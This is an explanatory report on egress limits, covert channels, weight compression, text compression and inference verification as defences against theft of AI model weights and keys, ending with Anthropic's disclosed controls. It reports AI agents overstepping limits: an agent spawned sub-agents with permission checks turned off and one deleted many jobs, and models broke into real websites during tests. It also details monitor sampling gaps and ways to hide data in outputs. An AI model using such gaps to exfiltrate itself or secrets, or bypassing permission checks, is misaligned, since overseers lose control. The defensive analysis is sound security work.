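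One possible leak on Lampson's list was the bill, because the program's owner has to receive a copy. A strict format could limit each bill to a few bits or tens of bits of leaked data, but Lampson thought that eliminating the leak would take more far-reaching measures. At 30 bits each, nine bills could carry a 256-bit key, while the weights would need more than a trillion bills.

Total isolation would solve the confinement problem, but Lampson considered it impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. His more practical alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of covert channels, his term for paths that nobody intended to carry information. An egress limit applies the same idea to the answers sent to customers, which are a legitimate channel in his terms.

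The US Defense Department's 1985 security criteria, usually called the Orange Book, gave figures for how much leakage to accept from computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy. On such computers, a malicious program might pass secret data through a covert channel to someone without clearance. The Orange Book classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.

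*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) summarised the limits for the more secure classes of system. Designers had to avoid covert channels above one bit per second, and the system had to be able to record the use of any above a tenth of a bit per second. In the lowest class with such limits, the limits covered only channels that work through stored data. Designers of systems in higher classes also had to consider channels that work through timing.

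The time needed to send a 256-bit key, such as an Ed25519 signing key, is 256 bits divided by the rate.

| Rate | Orange Book guidance | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 5 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | High above this rate | 2.6 seconds | 12,700 years |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 1.27 million years |
| 0.1 bits per second | No record needed below this rate | 42 minutes 40 seconds | 12.7 million years |

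A system could therefore follow the guidance and still leak a signing key in about 43 minutes without recording the leak. The same limits would make stealing model weights impractical.

Proctor and Neumann thought it was a mistake to tolerate slow channels. They argued that a slow channel delays a leak without preventing it, and that few security officers care only about how quickly they lose a secret. In one of their examples, a noisy channel carries only a millionth of a bit of usable information per second. A spy could still use it to get the answer to one yes-or-no question in just under 12 days.

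They allowed an exception for information that stops being secret before it can get out, and some credentials fit this description. At one bit per second, a 1 KB access token takes 2 hours 13 minutes to leave, so a token valid for only an hour would expire before all of it got out. A 40-byte token with the same lifetime would get out in just over five minutes and still work.

### How low a practical limit can go

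*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) gives an idea of what defenders can achieve on a real network. The study examined 230 billion lookups in DNS, the system that finds the numerical address behind a website's name. Even very cautious organisations usually have to allow these lookups.

Paxson and colleagues found that simple measures such as the volume of lookups didn't separate leaks from normal use, because normal use varied too much. On one day at a national research laboratory, more than 76,000 lookups contained names longer than 100 bytes, so flagging names by length alone would have given the analysts far too much to investigate.

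They instead estimated the most information that each computer could have sent to each outside domain by losslessly compressing the record of its lookups and measuring the compressed size. Repetitive traffic shrinks much more than traffic that carries a lot of new information. The estimate can be too high but not too low, so the method can't miss a leak above the chosen limit. It found 59 confirmed cases of DNS being used as a hidden connection.

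In networks where individual computers were visible, a limit of 4 kB a day for each computer and domain gave analysts one or two cases a week to investigate. That limit equals 0.37 bits per second, which is between the Orange Book's two lower thresholds. At that rate, sending 5 TB would take 3.4 million years, but 40 API keys could be sent every day. A whole site could send more, because the limit applies separately to each computer and domain.

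Paxson and colleagues considered a leak of one bit a day practically impossible to recognise without a great deal of other information, and they didn't expect to close the remaining gap by tightening the limit. Even at that rate, a 256-bit key would leak completely in less than nine months.

### The small message criterion

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explained why a rate limit is the wrong test for a short secret. Security analysts usually measured a covert channel by its capacity, the highest average rate at which it can carry information reliably over a very long time, but a channel with zero capacity can still leak information.

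In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows. But the first four bits arrive without error in only 15 units.

This channel would be useless for stealing a 256-bit key, since sending it would take longer than the age of the universe even if each unit of time were a billionth of a second. Their other example is more worrying because the channel carries 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise after that. It also has zero capacity, since capacity is a long-run average and 100 bits averaged over ever more time approaches zero.

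Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies what length of message a given system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. They left the values open because these depend on how sensitive the information is, and suggested that an organisation could tighten them when more is at stake.

Proctor and Neumann believed that designers could build practical systems without covert channels if each processor handled only one level of secrecy. Moskowitz and Kang disagreed because they thought the need for reliability would always leave some channels. For example, a database has to confirm that it has saved an update, and that confirmation can carry information.

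Adding noise to a covert channel makes it less useful to a spy but also makes the system worse for everyone else. In one model, 15 users must all accept an update before the database saves it. If each refuses at random 10% of the time, an honest user needs about five tries on average to save an update.

An AI company can't close its outgoing channel either, but it can apply Proctor and Neumann's idea of separation to many credentials. For example, it can keep the key that signs software updates off the inference servers, which have to hold the weights.

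If a credential has to be somewhere an intruder could reach it, the company has few options under the small message criterion, which covers length, accuracy and time. The format largely fixes the length. The thief needs a nearly perfect copy but can guess a few missing characters, at the risk that the issuer notices the failed attempts. The company can control the time by deciding how long the credential remains valid.

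If a company replaces a 256-bit key every 90 days, the key will expire before it fully leaks only if the leak is slower than one bit every eight hours. With hourly replacement, that limit rises to 0.07 bits per second. Permitted traffic is far faster than either rate, so replacing the key won't stop it from leaking, but it does limit how long a thief can use it.

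## Experiments on compressing weights and on tightening output limits

How long an output cap can delay the theft of model weights depends on the size of the weights and on how much text customers need. A thief can compress the weights before sending them, and a developer can compress the text and lower the cap to match. The developer can also check that each answer is one the model would normally produce, which leaves less room for hidden data. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

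### Shrinking weights that someone will repair later

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run. The compressed model has to work immediately and answer quickly, which in practice limits compression to about fourfold. A thief can accept a file that doesn't work at first and repair it later with further training. In the workshop paper *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika reported that this allows up to 16-fold compression. Brown and colleagues then developed the idea further.

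The method is an elaborate form of rounding. It replaces each small group of weights with the closest match from a list of typical patterns, so the file only needs to store which pattern goes where. Ordinary training on public text then repairs the model.

The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column below shows how much of the original model's lead over guessing remained.

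| Model and repair text | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion text tokens | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 | 100% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 97% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 95% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B, 50 million text tokens | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 | 100% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 89% |
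| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 80% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 | 52% |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the small model lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model compressed to the same size with a leading method designed for running models efficiently scored no better than guessing. A model that started from random weights and received the same repair training also scored no better than guessing, which means the knowledge came from the compressed file and not from the repair text.

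MMLU may understate the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's average prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 nats, which makes it about 50% more uncertain about each next token. Such small errors could add up in long tasks such as programming.

Qwen2-7B did much worse, but it was also repaired with only a twentieth of the text, despite having nearly five times as many parameters. That is about one-ninetieth as much text per parameter, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed longer training. At 1.52 bits it scored 48.5, below the 56.5 of the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B, which anyone can download. A damaged copy of a frontier model would likewise be of little value if it performed worse than the best open models.

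### The 160-fold figure

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They base this estimate only on weight error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They didn't run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models because they lacked the resources.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. If the weights were independent random numbers following a bell curve, even the best possible compression to 0.1 bits each would lose about 87% of their variance. A truly small error at that size would therefore mean that the 70-billion-parameter model's weights are extremely regular. But if the error was not adjusted for the scale of the weights, it could look small just because the weights are small numbers. The team did test the Pythia models,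 a family of small open models, on text. Performance began to drop sharply at 0.5 to 0.6 bits per weight for the smallest one, and the trend was less clear for the larger ones.

The 1/32 compression in the transfer-time calculation, or half a bit per parameter, has better support. The nearest measured case is the small model at 0.58 bits per parameter, which kept about three-quarters of its margin over random guessing.

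### What compression saves on a model that is already compact

All these ratios start from 16 bits per parameter, but developers often store and serve models in smaller formats. A 5 TB model with 5 trillion one-byte parameters would shrink sevenfold, to 719 GB, at 1.15 bits per parameter. Kimi K3, which already uses about 4 bits per parameter, would shrink only about fourfold, to 400 GB.

The running count described earlier can catch a 719 GB theft that takes up to 23 days, but a 312.5 GB theft only if it finishes within just over four days. Dividing 5 TB by 16 therefore makes detection look harder than the best-supported result implies.

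The other large uncertainty is how much training the repair would take. The billion text tokens used to repair Qwen2-1.5B were about 0.014% of its original training text. If a frontier model trained on 50 trillion tokens needed the same share, its repair would take 7 billion tokens. If it instead needed the same number of tokens per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters would take 3.3 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Many criminal groups might manage the smaller repair, but the larger one would probably require a state or a large company.

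### Defences built into the weights

Compression exploits patterns in the weights, so one defence is to reduce those patterns. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model of the same size, on 100 million text tokens with a penalty for similarity between rows of its weights. This made the weights 3 to 10% harder to compress. The text-only theft described earlier would then take 194 to 207 days instead of 188, a delay that hardly justifies retraining a model.

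They also tested the earlier suggestion of regularly rearranging a model's numbers to stop a thief from combining fragments, an idea they credit to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. This is possible because some parts of a model use only the product of two grids of numbers, so a developer can change both grids and keep the product the same, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24.

The unchanged product is also the weakness, because it gives a thief a fixed reference for matching up the fragments. Brown and colleagues found that a standard calculation could undo the rearrangement, and they got a single layer working again after tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so rearrangement does add work for the thief, but it can't guarantee protection. Adding noise to the weights increased the thief's reconstruction error by nearly 50% and lowered performance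 on MMLU by 6%, but they expected a skilled attacker to filter out the noise.

Brown and colleagues had the most confidence in forensic watermarks. A developer slightly changes selected weights to encode 128 bits recording when and where that copy was in use. If the model turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the mark to identify the data centre or server it came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor, and the full message survived further training on 1.2 million text tokens.

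That test was much gentler than the theft the same researchers describe, in which the thief would compress the weights to a fraction of their size and then train them on perhaps a billion text tokens, over 800 times as many as in the test. Brown and colleagues report no test of the watermark after compression, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. Reading the watermark also requires access to the stolen weights, so it can't help while a thief runs the model in private. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't slow the theft, though it could help investigators find the breach.

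### Compressing text so that the cap can come down

The upload cap proposed in Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. If the servers compress each answer and a machine outside the restricted area restores it, the developer can set a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much room this could save.

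Language models are good at compressing text because they predict it. The sender and receiver run the same small model, which gives each possible next text token a probability p. The sender uses about log₂(1/p) bits to identify the actual token. A token with a 50% probability takes about one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten.

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to losslessly compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. They then sorted the conversations by topic and trained adapters for ten of the topics. The right adapter compressed the text to 9%. When software chose the adapter from the customer's question alone, it identified the right topic only 55% of the time, but the text still shrank to 10%. Even the wrong adapters compressed it to 13% on average. On a second collection of conversations, adapters reduced the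 compressed size from 17% to 10%.

Saving more than this requires changing the text. When Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the results compressed to 3.4 to 3.9% of the original size. Ordinary solutions to the same problems compressed to 6.3 to 7.3%. The rewritten solutions were about a quarter as long but harder to predict, so the saving was only about twofold. Choosing the most compressible answers changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. They didn't measure whether the answers became less clear or less useful for learning, which customers would presumably care about.

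Greenblatt had hoped for 0.1 bits per text token. Compression to 9% gives about 1.4 bits, and rewriting lowers this to roughly 0.6 bits per text token of the original answer. Even at 0.1 bits, the strong guarantee already looked unattainable for a popular public model, so these results don't make it attainable.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the restricted area drafts a solution and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its third step is correct. A large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its draft. The servers inside can run an identical copy of the small model to work out what it will ask, so the questions don't have to cross the boundary. Only the ten answers have to leave, for a total of ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical Opus solution to a competition problem.

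Rinberg and colleagues tested this on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, asked the questions and Opus answered them. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, Haiku then solved 23 to 72% on the easier sets and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from a set with only 12 such problems.

In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions and recovered 19% of problems across the pooled set of 557, compared with 21% when Opus answered them. Most of the gain therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, and the ten bits from Opus added about two percentage points. When Opus also wrote the questions, the pooled figure rose to 25%, which suggests that asking good questions is part of the difficulty.

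Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered. A real service wouldn't have an answer key, so its results would probably be worse. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Some problems don't suit the format. If the small model can't calculate the square root of 17, for example, ten yes-or-no answers are unlikely to give it the decimals.

### Days gained for a model and for an adapter

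*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts these ratios into protection times. It assumes that a developer lowers the cap by as much as the text shrinks, and that a thief then uses the whole connection.

| Treatment of outgoing text | 1 TB of weights, 1 TB of text a day | 100 MB adapter, 1 GB of traffic a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Lossless compression | 5 days | half a day |
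| Lossless compression with topic adapters | 10 days | 1 day |
| Rewriting, then compression | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 days, hypothetical | 25 days, hypothetical |

The last row is calculated as if ten yes-or-no answers could replace every response, but in the experiments they couldn't. A service would have to send the full text whenever the method failed. If it failed on half of all responses and the service compressed those to 10% of their original size, the average response would shrink to about 5% of its original size, which gives 20 days rather than 250.

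The 20-day figure also has limited support, because it comes from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The 10-day figure is better supported for ordinary chat, but only for text. Image files are usually compressed already, so a service that sends many of them would gain much less from further compression.

Extending the time needed to steal the adapter from 2.4 hours to a day could matter, because a small team may have nobody watching its network overnight and a day-long theft would run into working hours. But the estimate applies ratios measured on chatbot conversations to all of a team's outgoing traffic, including traffic from programming agents and calls to other services. Some of that traffic may already be compressed, and the team may not control the software at the other end.

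The sender and receiver must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, but different machines often produce slightly different ones. A tiny mismatch can garble everything that follows. Rinberg and colleagues restart the encoding at intervals to confine the damage to one block of text, but they consider reliable operation across different machines an open problem.

### When both sides compress

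The thief's compression of the weights counteracts the developer's compression of the output text. The table below combines the two for 5 TB of weights at one byte per parameter and 1 TB of text a day. It assumes that lossless methods compress the text tenfold and rewriting compresses it 20-fold.

| What the thief sends | Cap of 1 TB a day | Cap of 100 GB a day (lossless) | Cap of 50 GB a day (rewriting) |
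|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 5 TB | 5 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| 1.15 bits per parameter, 719 GB | 17 hours | 7 days | 14 days |
| 0.58 bits per parameter, 363 GB | 9 hours | 3.6 days | 7 days |

If the developer uses lossless compression and the thief compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft takes about a week under the cap, not much longer than the five days it takes when neither side compresses. If the developer leaves the text uncompressed, it may take less than a day. Text compression therefore helps mainly by cancelling out the thief's advantage. The thief's compression also damages the model, which then needs repair, while the developer's leaves customers' text intact.

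Tighter output limits do very little to protect small secrets. Rinberg and colleagues imagine a setup where the most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers, while a weaker model outside writes the full responses. At ten bits per response, an intruder would need 4 trillion responses to send 5 TB, but only 26 to send a 256-bit signing key and 80 to send a 100-byte API key.

Rinberg and colleagues also warn that attackers can use the same compression. A shorter message is easier to hide, and at 1.4 bits per token, a page of research notes (about 1,000 text tokens) would shrink to around 175 bytes, less than twice the size of an API key.

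### Checking that answers match honest inference

A thief who hides data inside normal-looking answers is limited by how much each answer can carry. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) proposes using a language model to flag outgoing text that looks improbable. Even if 1 GB a day escaped the filter, sending 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days. A filter like this should catch gibberish, but a thief can still encode data in the choice between fluent ways of saying the same thing.

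Rinberg's 2025 paper on inference verification, which Karvonen also worked on, uses a stricter test. An inference server chooses each token by calculating probabilities and drawing a random number. If the system records the seed for the random numbers, a trusted second machine can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same token. A thief who changes the choice of tokens to encode data would produce a mismatch.

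Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because the order in which hardware adds numbers affects how it rounds them. More than 98% of text tokens still come out the same, and the rest are usually switches between a few close candidates. The verifier therefore estimates how likely it is that ordinary rounding differences produced each token. It accepts plausible tokens and classes implausible ones as suspicious if they are among the model's top few choices, or as dangerous if they are not.

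One reader asked what would happen if the thief requested something unpredictable, such as a list of random numbers. Karvonen replied that the answer is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't know the seed. He asked an open model ten times for one more random number, under nearly fixed conditions, and got only two different answers. Weight data in place of the expected number would stand out.

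### The 0.5% that remains

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real chatbot prompts, with responses of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, verification left less than 0.5% of the channel usable for hidden data, which would slow exfiltration more than 200-fold. Much longer prompts weakened the method only slightly.

The false-positive rate for this result was about 0.01%, so the verifier wrongly classed about one honest text token in 10,000 as dangerous. The paper also mentions 0.1%, but only as an example of how a developer might choose a threshold. At 0.01%, if the errors are independent, an honest response of 500 text tokens has about a 5% chance of containing at least one false positive. Security staff couldn't investigate every flag, so the system would have to combine scores by customer, server or over time.

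For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, 0.5% is 5 GB a day.

| What the thief hides | Size | Time at 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 5 TB | 1,000 days |
| Weights at 1.15 bits per parameter | 719 GB | 144 days |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 29 minutes |
| API key | 100 bytes | 0.002 seconds |

The remaining channel is slow for weights, but it could carry 50 million API keys a day. The adapter in this table is on a large service. If all of the small team's 1 GB of daily traffic were model output that the team could verify, 0.5% would be 5 MB a day, and a 100 MB adapter would take 20 days to exfiltrate. That is much longer than the one or two days the team could expect from text compression.

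The 200-fold slowdown assumes that, without verification, a thief fills every text token with stolen data, about 17 bits each. Such responses would be gibberish, and a much simpler filter could stop them. The thief in the transfer-time calculation instead hides about 5 bits per word in fluent text, or a little under 4 bits per text token. Verification limits this thief to less than 0.09 bits per text token, which is about a 40-fold slowdown. Stealing the compressed weights would then take about 20 years instead of 188 days.

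The 0.5% figure is an upper limit, and a real thief would probably achieve much less. To reach it, an outsider would need an exact copy of the model's probabilities, which is hard to get before stealing the model. However, the experiment used ordinary prompts. A thief could look for prompts where several candidate outputs are nearly tied, and the researchers acknowledge that this might raise the limit.

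Developers could also try to eliminate the rounding differences. Researchers have shown that this is possible on matching hardware, though it takes about 60% more computation. This would close the hidden channel in principle, but the developer would still need a trusted machine to check the answers.

### Why verification is weaker against small secrets

Verification works only if the thief can't tamper with the verifier, the logs or the random seeds, and doesn't know which responses the developer will check. The developer would normally check only a sample. If 1% of responses contain stolen data, 460 random checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. For a theft that takes months, the researchers estimate that checking fewer than one response in 10,000 is enough.

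The same sampling rate would rarely catch a stolen key. An intruder who controls the server could place a whole key openly in one response, and if the verifier checks one response in 10,000, that response has a 99.99% chance of going unchecked. Sending 5 TB of weights this way would take nearly 5 billion responses of 500 text tokens each, and the verifier would check hundreds of thousands of them.

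A developer could verify every response before sending it. Verifying a response is three to ten times faster than generating it, so this would add between a tenth and a third to the computing power needed. The intruder would then have to hide the key in the small variation that the check still allows. At 0.085 bits per text token, an 800-bit key would need about 9,400 tokens, or 19 responses of 500 tokens each. This takes more effort than pasting the key into a response, but one account could receive all 19 in an afternoon.

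Verification also assumes that the server is the attacker. It checks only whether the recorded model produced the text, so it can't tell whether the text is safe to send. If an AI agent reads a password in a file and includes it in a message, by mistake or because someone tricked it, the verifier will reproduce the message and let it through. It also can't stop someone from training another model on answers that the recorded model did produce.

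## What AI developers disclose about the controls they use

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its model weights. It was about to release Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). ASL-3 involved more than 100 security controls, many of which followed established practice at other security-conscious companies. The bandwidth controls were more unusual because they use the size of the weights to make them harder to steal.

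Anthropic described a control that limits how fast data can leave its protected systems and lets security systems block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. Its full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), called this control "experimental".

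For this work, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which it said had helped it detect and respond to attacks. For small secrets, this knowledge may be more useful than the limit, because it makes connections to unusual destinations easier to spot.

### Ten controls, sorted by what they protect

In April 2026, Anthropic listed its ten most notable controls for protecting weights. The last column of the table below shows the kind of theft each one mainly hinders.

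| Control | How it works | Mainly hinders theft or misuse of |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow down transfers out of sensitive environments | Weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Weights |
| Two-party approval | A second employee must approve access to weights and other sensitive resources | Weights |
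| Hardware security keys | Staff log in with a physical device tied to the genuine website | Credentials |
| Device authorization | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems with weights | Credentials |
| Short sessions | Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Credentials |
| Network source rules | Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations | Credentials |
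| Software allowlisting | Employee devices run only pre-approved programs | Both |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Both |
| Central monitoring | Software collects logs and flags anomalies | Both |

Only the bandwidth limits depend on the weights being large. The storage restrictions cover a route those limits could miss, since someone with access to a cloud account might copy the weights to another account at the same provider without using the company's outgoing connection. Two-party approval applies before anyone has a copy. To get access, an employee has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

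None of the four credential controls would stop a 100-byte secret from leaving. The hardware keys make it harder to steal a login with a fake web page. The other three make a stolen credential less useful, a protection that has no equivalent for stolen weights. A one-hour session copied at a random moment has half an hour left on average, and until it expires the network source rules should still reject requests from the thief's own computers.

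These rules are weaker against someone who is already inside. An intruder who controls an employee's approved laptop can send requests from an approved device and location, and wait for the employee to log in again. An AI agent running on the company's own machines also starts from an approved location. Anthropic noted that Claude Mythos Preview's occasional access to sensitive systems increased the risk of exposing data.

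The listed controls offer less protection for items of intermediate size. The approval rules may cover an adapter, since it consists of weights, but the bandwidth limits would hardly slow its exfiltration. Anthropic says its wider security programme also covers customer data and intellectual property other than weights, but it gives few details.

### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk (the risk that models act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

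Anthropic listed the same controls for protecting model weights in April and August, but made more redactions in August. In April, only the entry for two-party approval had a note that Anthropic had removed text. In August, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found more weaknesses or wrote more frankly for the employees and reviewers who can read the full version.

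Sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack remain out of scope, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently protect against them. It expects protection to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and because attackers are improving faster than defences. Anthropic is also closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

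Securing model weights also doesn't prevent every kind of unauthorised use. The same commentary describes contractors who used an improperly obtained API key to reach Mythos Preview in April without accessing its weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. Most of this work came from a company-wide effort that began in early April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy.

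Blocking outbound traffic by default helps protect small secrets because it restricts where data can go, whatever its size. A thief can't send even a single key to an unapproved server but can still try the approved destinations, so the protection depends on how many exceptions there are and what they allow. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among its next steps.

Cutting standing access may not shrink the group of insiders that Anthropic leaves out of scope, because that group includes anyone who can request temporary access. But someone who has to request access each time needs a colleague's approval and leaves a record.

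Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills to keep API keys outside the test environment, and it follows the same rule itself. For example, a program outside the environment could add the key to each request, so that the model can use the service without seeing the key. This is more reliable than trying to recognise a key in outgoing text, because the model has no key to leak.

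### How much agent activity the monitors see

Automated monitors also review what Anthropic's internal AI agents do, mostly after the fact. Their coverage varies greatly, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One monitor checks all the output of some common agent tools when the model reasons at length. Another, which is also given the instructions the model received, checks 25% of the higher-impact actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools.

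At a sampling rate of 0.2%, an agent that leaks a password in a single action has a 99.8% chance of escaping that monitor's sample. If the monitor selects actions independently, an agent would have to take about 350 actions for the monitor to have an even chance of checking at least one. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

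Detection also depends on the monitor flagging a problem and a second-stage filter passing the warning on. In a small test described in April, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a security exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four of them. The filter discards 95% of the initial warnings. About 30 summaries a week reached a researcher, rising to about 50 by August.

Some agents weren't monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, but if an agent had only copied a key, nothing would have been missing. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

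Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, so the August rates may be out of date. It also added a real-time classifier to its own hacking tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking is especially important for a small secret such as a key, because a warning after the key has left is useful only if someone then revokes it.

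### Isolated networks and verified outputs

In its 2025 report, Anthropic suggested that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections, and described bandwidth limits as a step in that direction. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, records slow progress since then. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to learn how much those practices would reduce productivity. It hadn't focused on the physical security that an air-gapped site would need.

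Anthropic now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It hasn't said how isolated they will be, but servers that answer customers will still need some connection to the outside.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a specific set of weights. This resembles the inference verification described in the previous section, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for how much hidden data could still get through. The company says it has a broader aim, which is to be confident that nobody has tampered with the stream of text tokens.

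As part of this work, it began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. A signature can show that text changed after a server signed it. But if an intruder controls the server and hides data in the text before signing, the signature will still be valid, so the check on the weights would have to catch the theft.

### RAND's levels and the draft SL5 guidance

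*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, is the usual benchmark for these controls. It describes 38 ways of attacking a developer and defines five security levels according to the attackers each should withstand. The highest, SL5, should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic leaves such operations out of scope. RAND recommended keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and making it harder to extract weights through the interfaces people use to run the model. Two-party approval and the cuts in standing access follow the same approach.

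The SL5 Task Force is working out what the highest security level would require in practice. Its draft guidance includes physical limits on bandwidth if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. The slow cables in Greenblatt's proposal would be one such limit.

By the earlier estimates, a popular public model probably doesn't meet this condition for long, but a model used only inside a company might. If the company's staff needed 10 GB of output a day from beyond the boundary, sending 5 TB of weights through a cable limited to that rate would take 500 days. A 100 MB adapter could still get through in 14 minutes.

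Other developers have disclosed similar ideas in less detail. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research infrastructure blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only approved routes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well a model should be protected as its capabilities grow. These recommendations are targets and don't show which controls are already working.

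### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has not disclosed its bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would delay a theft. A delay of either half a day or 50 days would fit the company's description of making theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. This reason is stronger for alarms than for caps, because a thief who knows that an alarm sounds at 150 GB a day can avoid it by sending 140 GB, while knowing the cap doesn't make it possible to exceed it. Publishing a rounded minimum for the days of protection a cap provides would therefore help a thief little, though it might show which sites or models had the weakest protection.

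Outside reviewers have examined some of Anthropic's controls. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that third-party audits of its initial ASL-3 design had led to important suggestions, and that it would continue to hire specialists to simulate attacks. It didn't publish the audits. In early 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

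METR also reviewed one part of the February 2026 risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case that the risk was very low. The review concerned automated research, so it provides no evidence either way about the weight controls, but it shows that an outside reader with access to non-public material can reach a different conclusion from the company.

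Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, could have requested an external review for the August report but had not. He was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from exfiltrating themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic discovered its models had broken into real websites during tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

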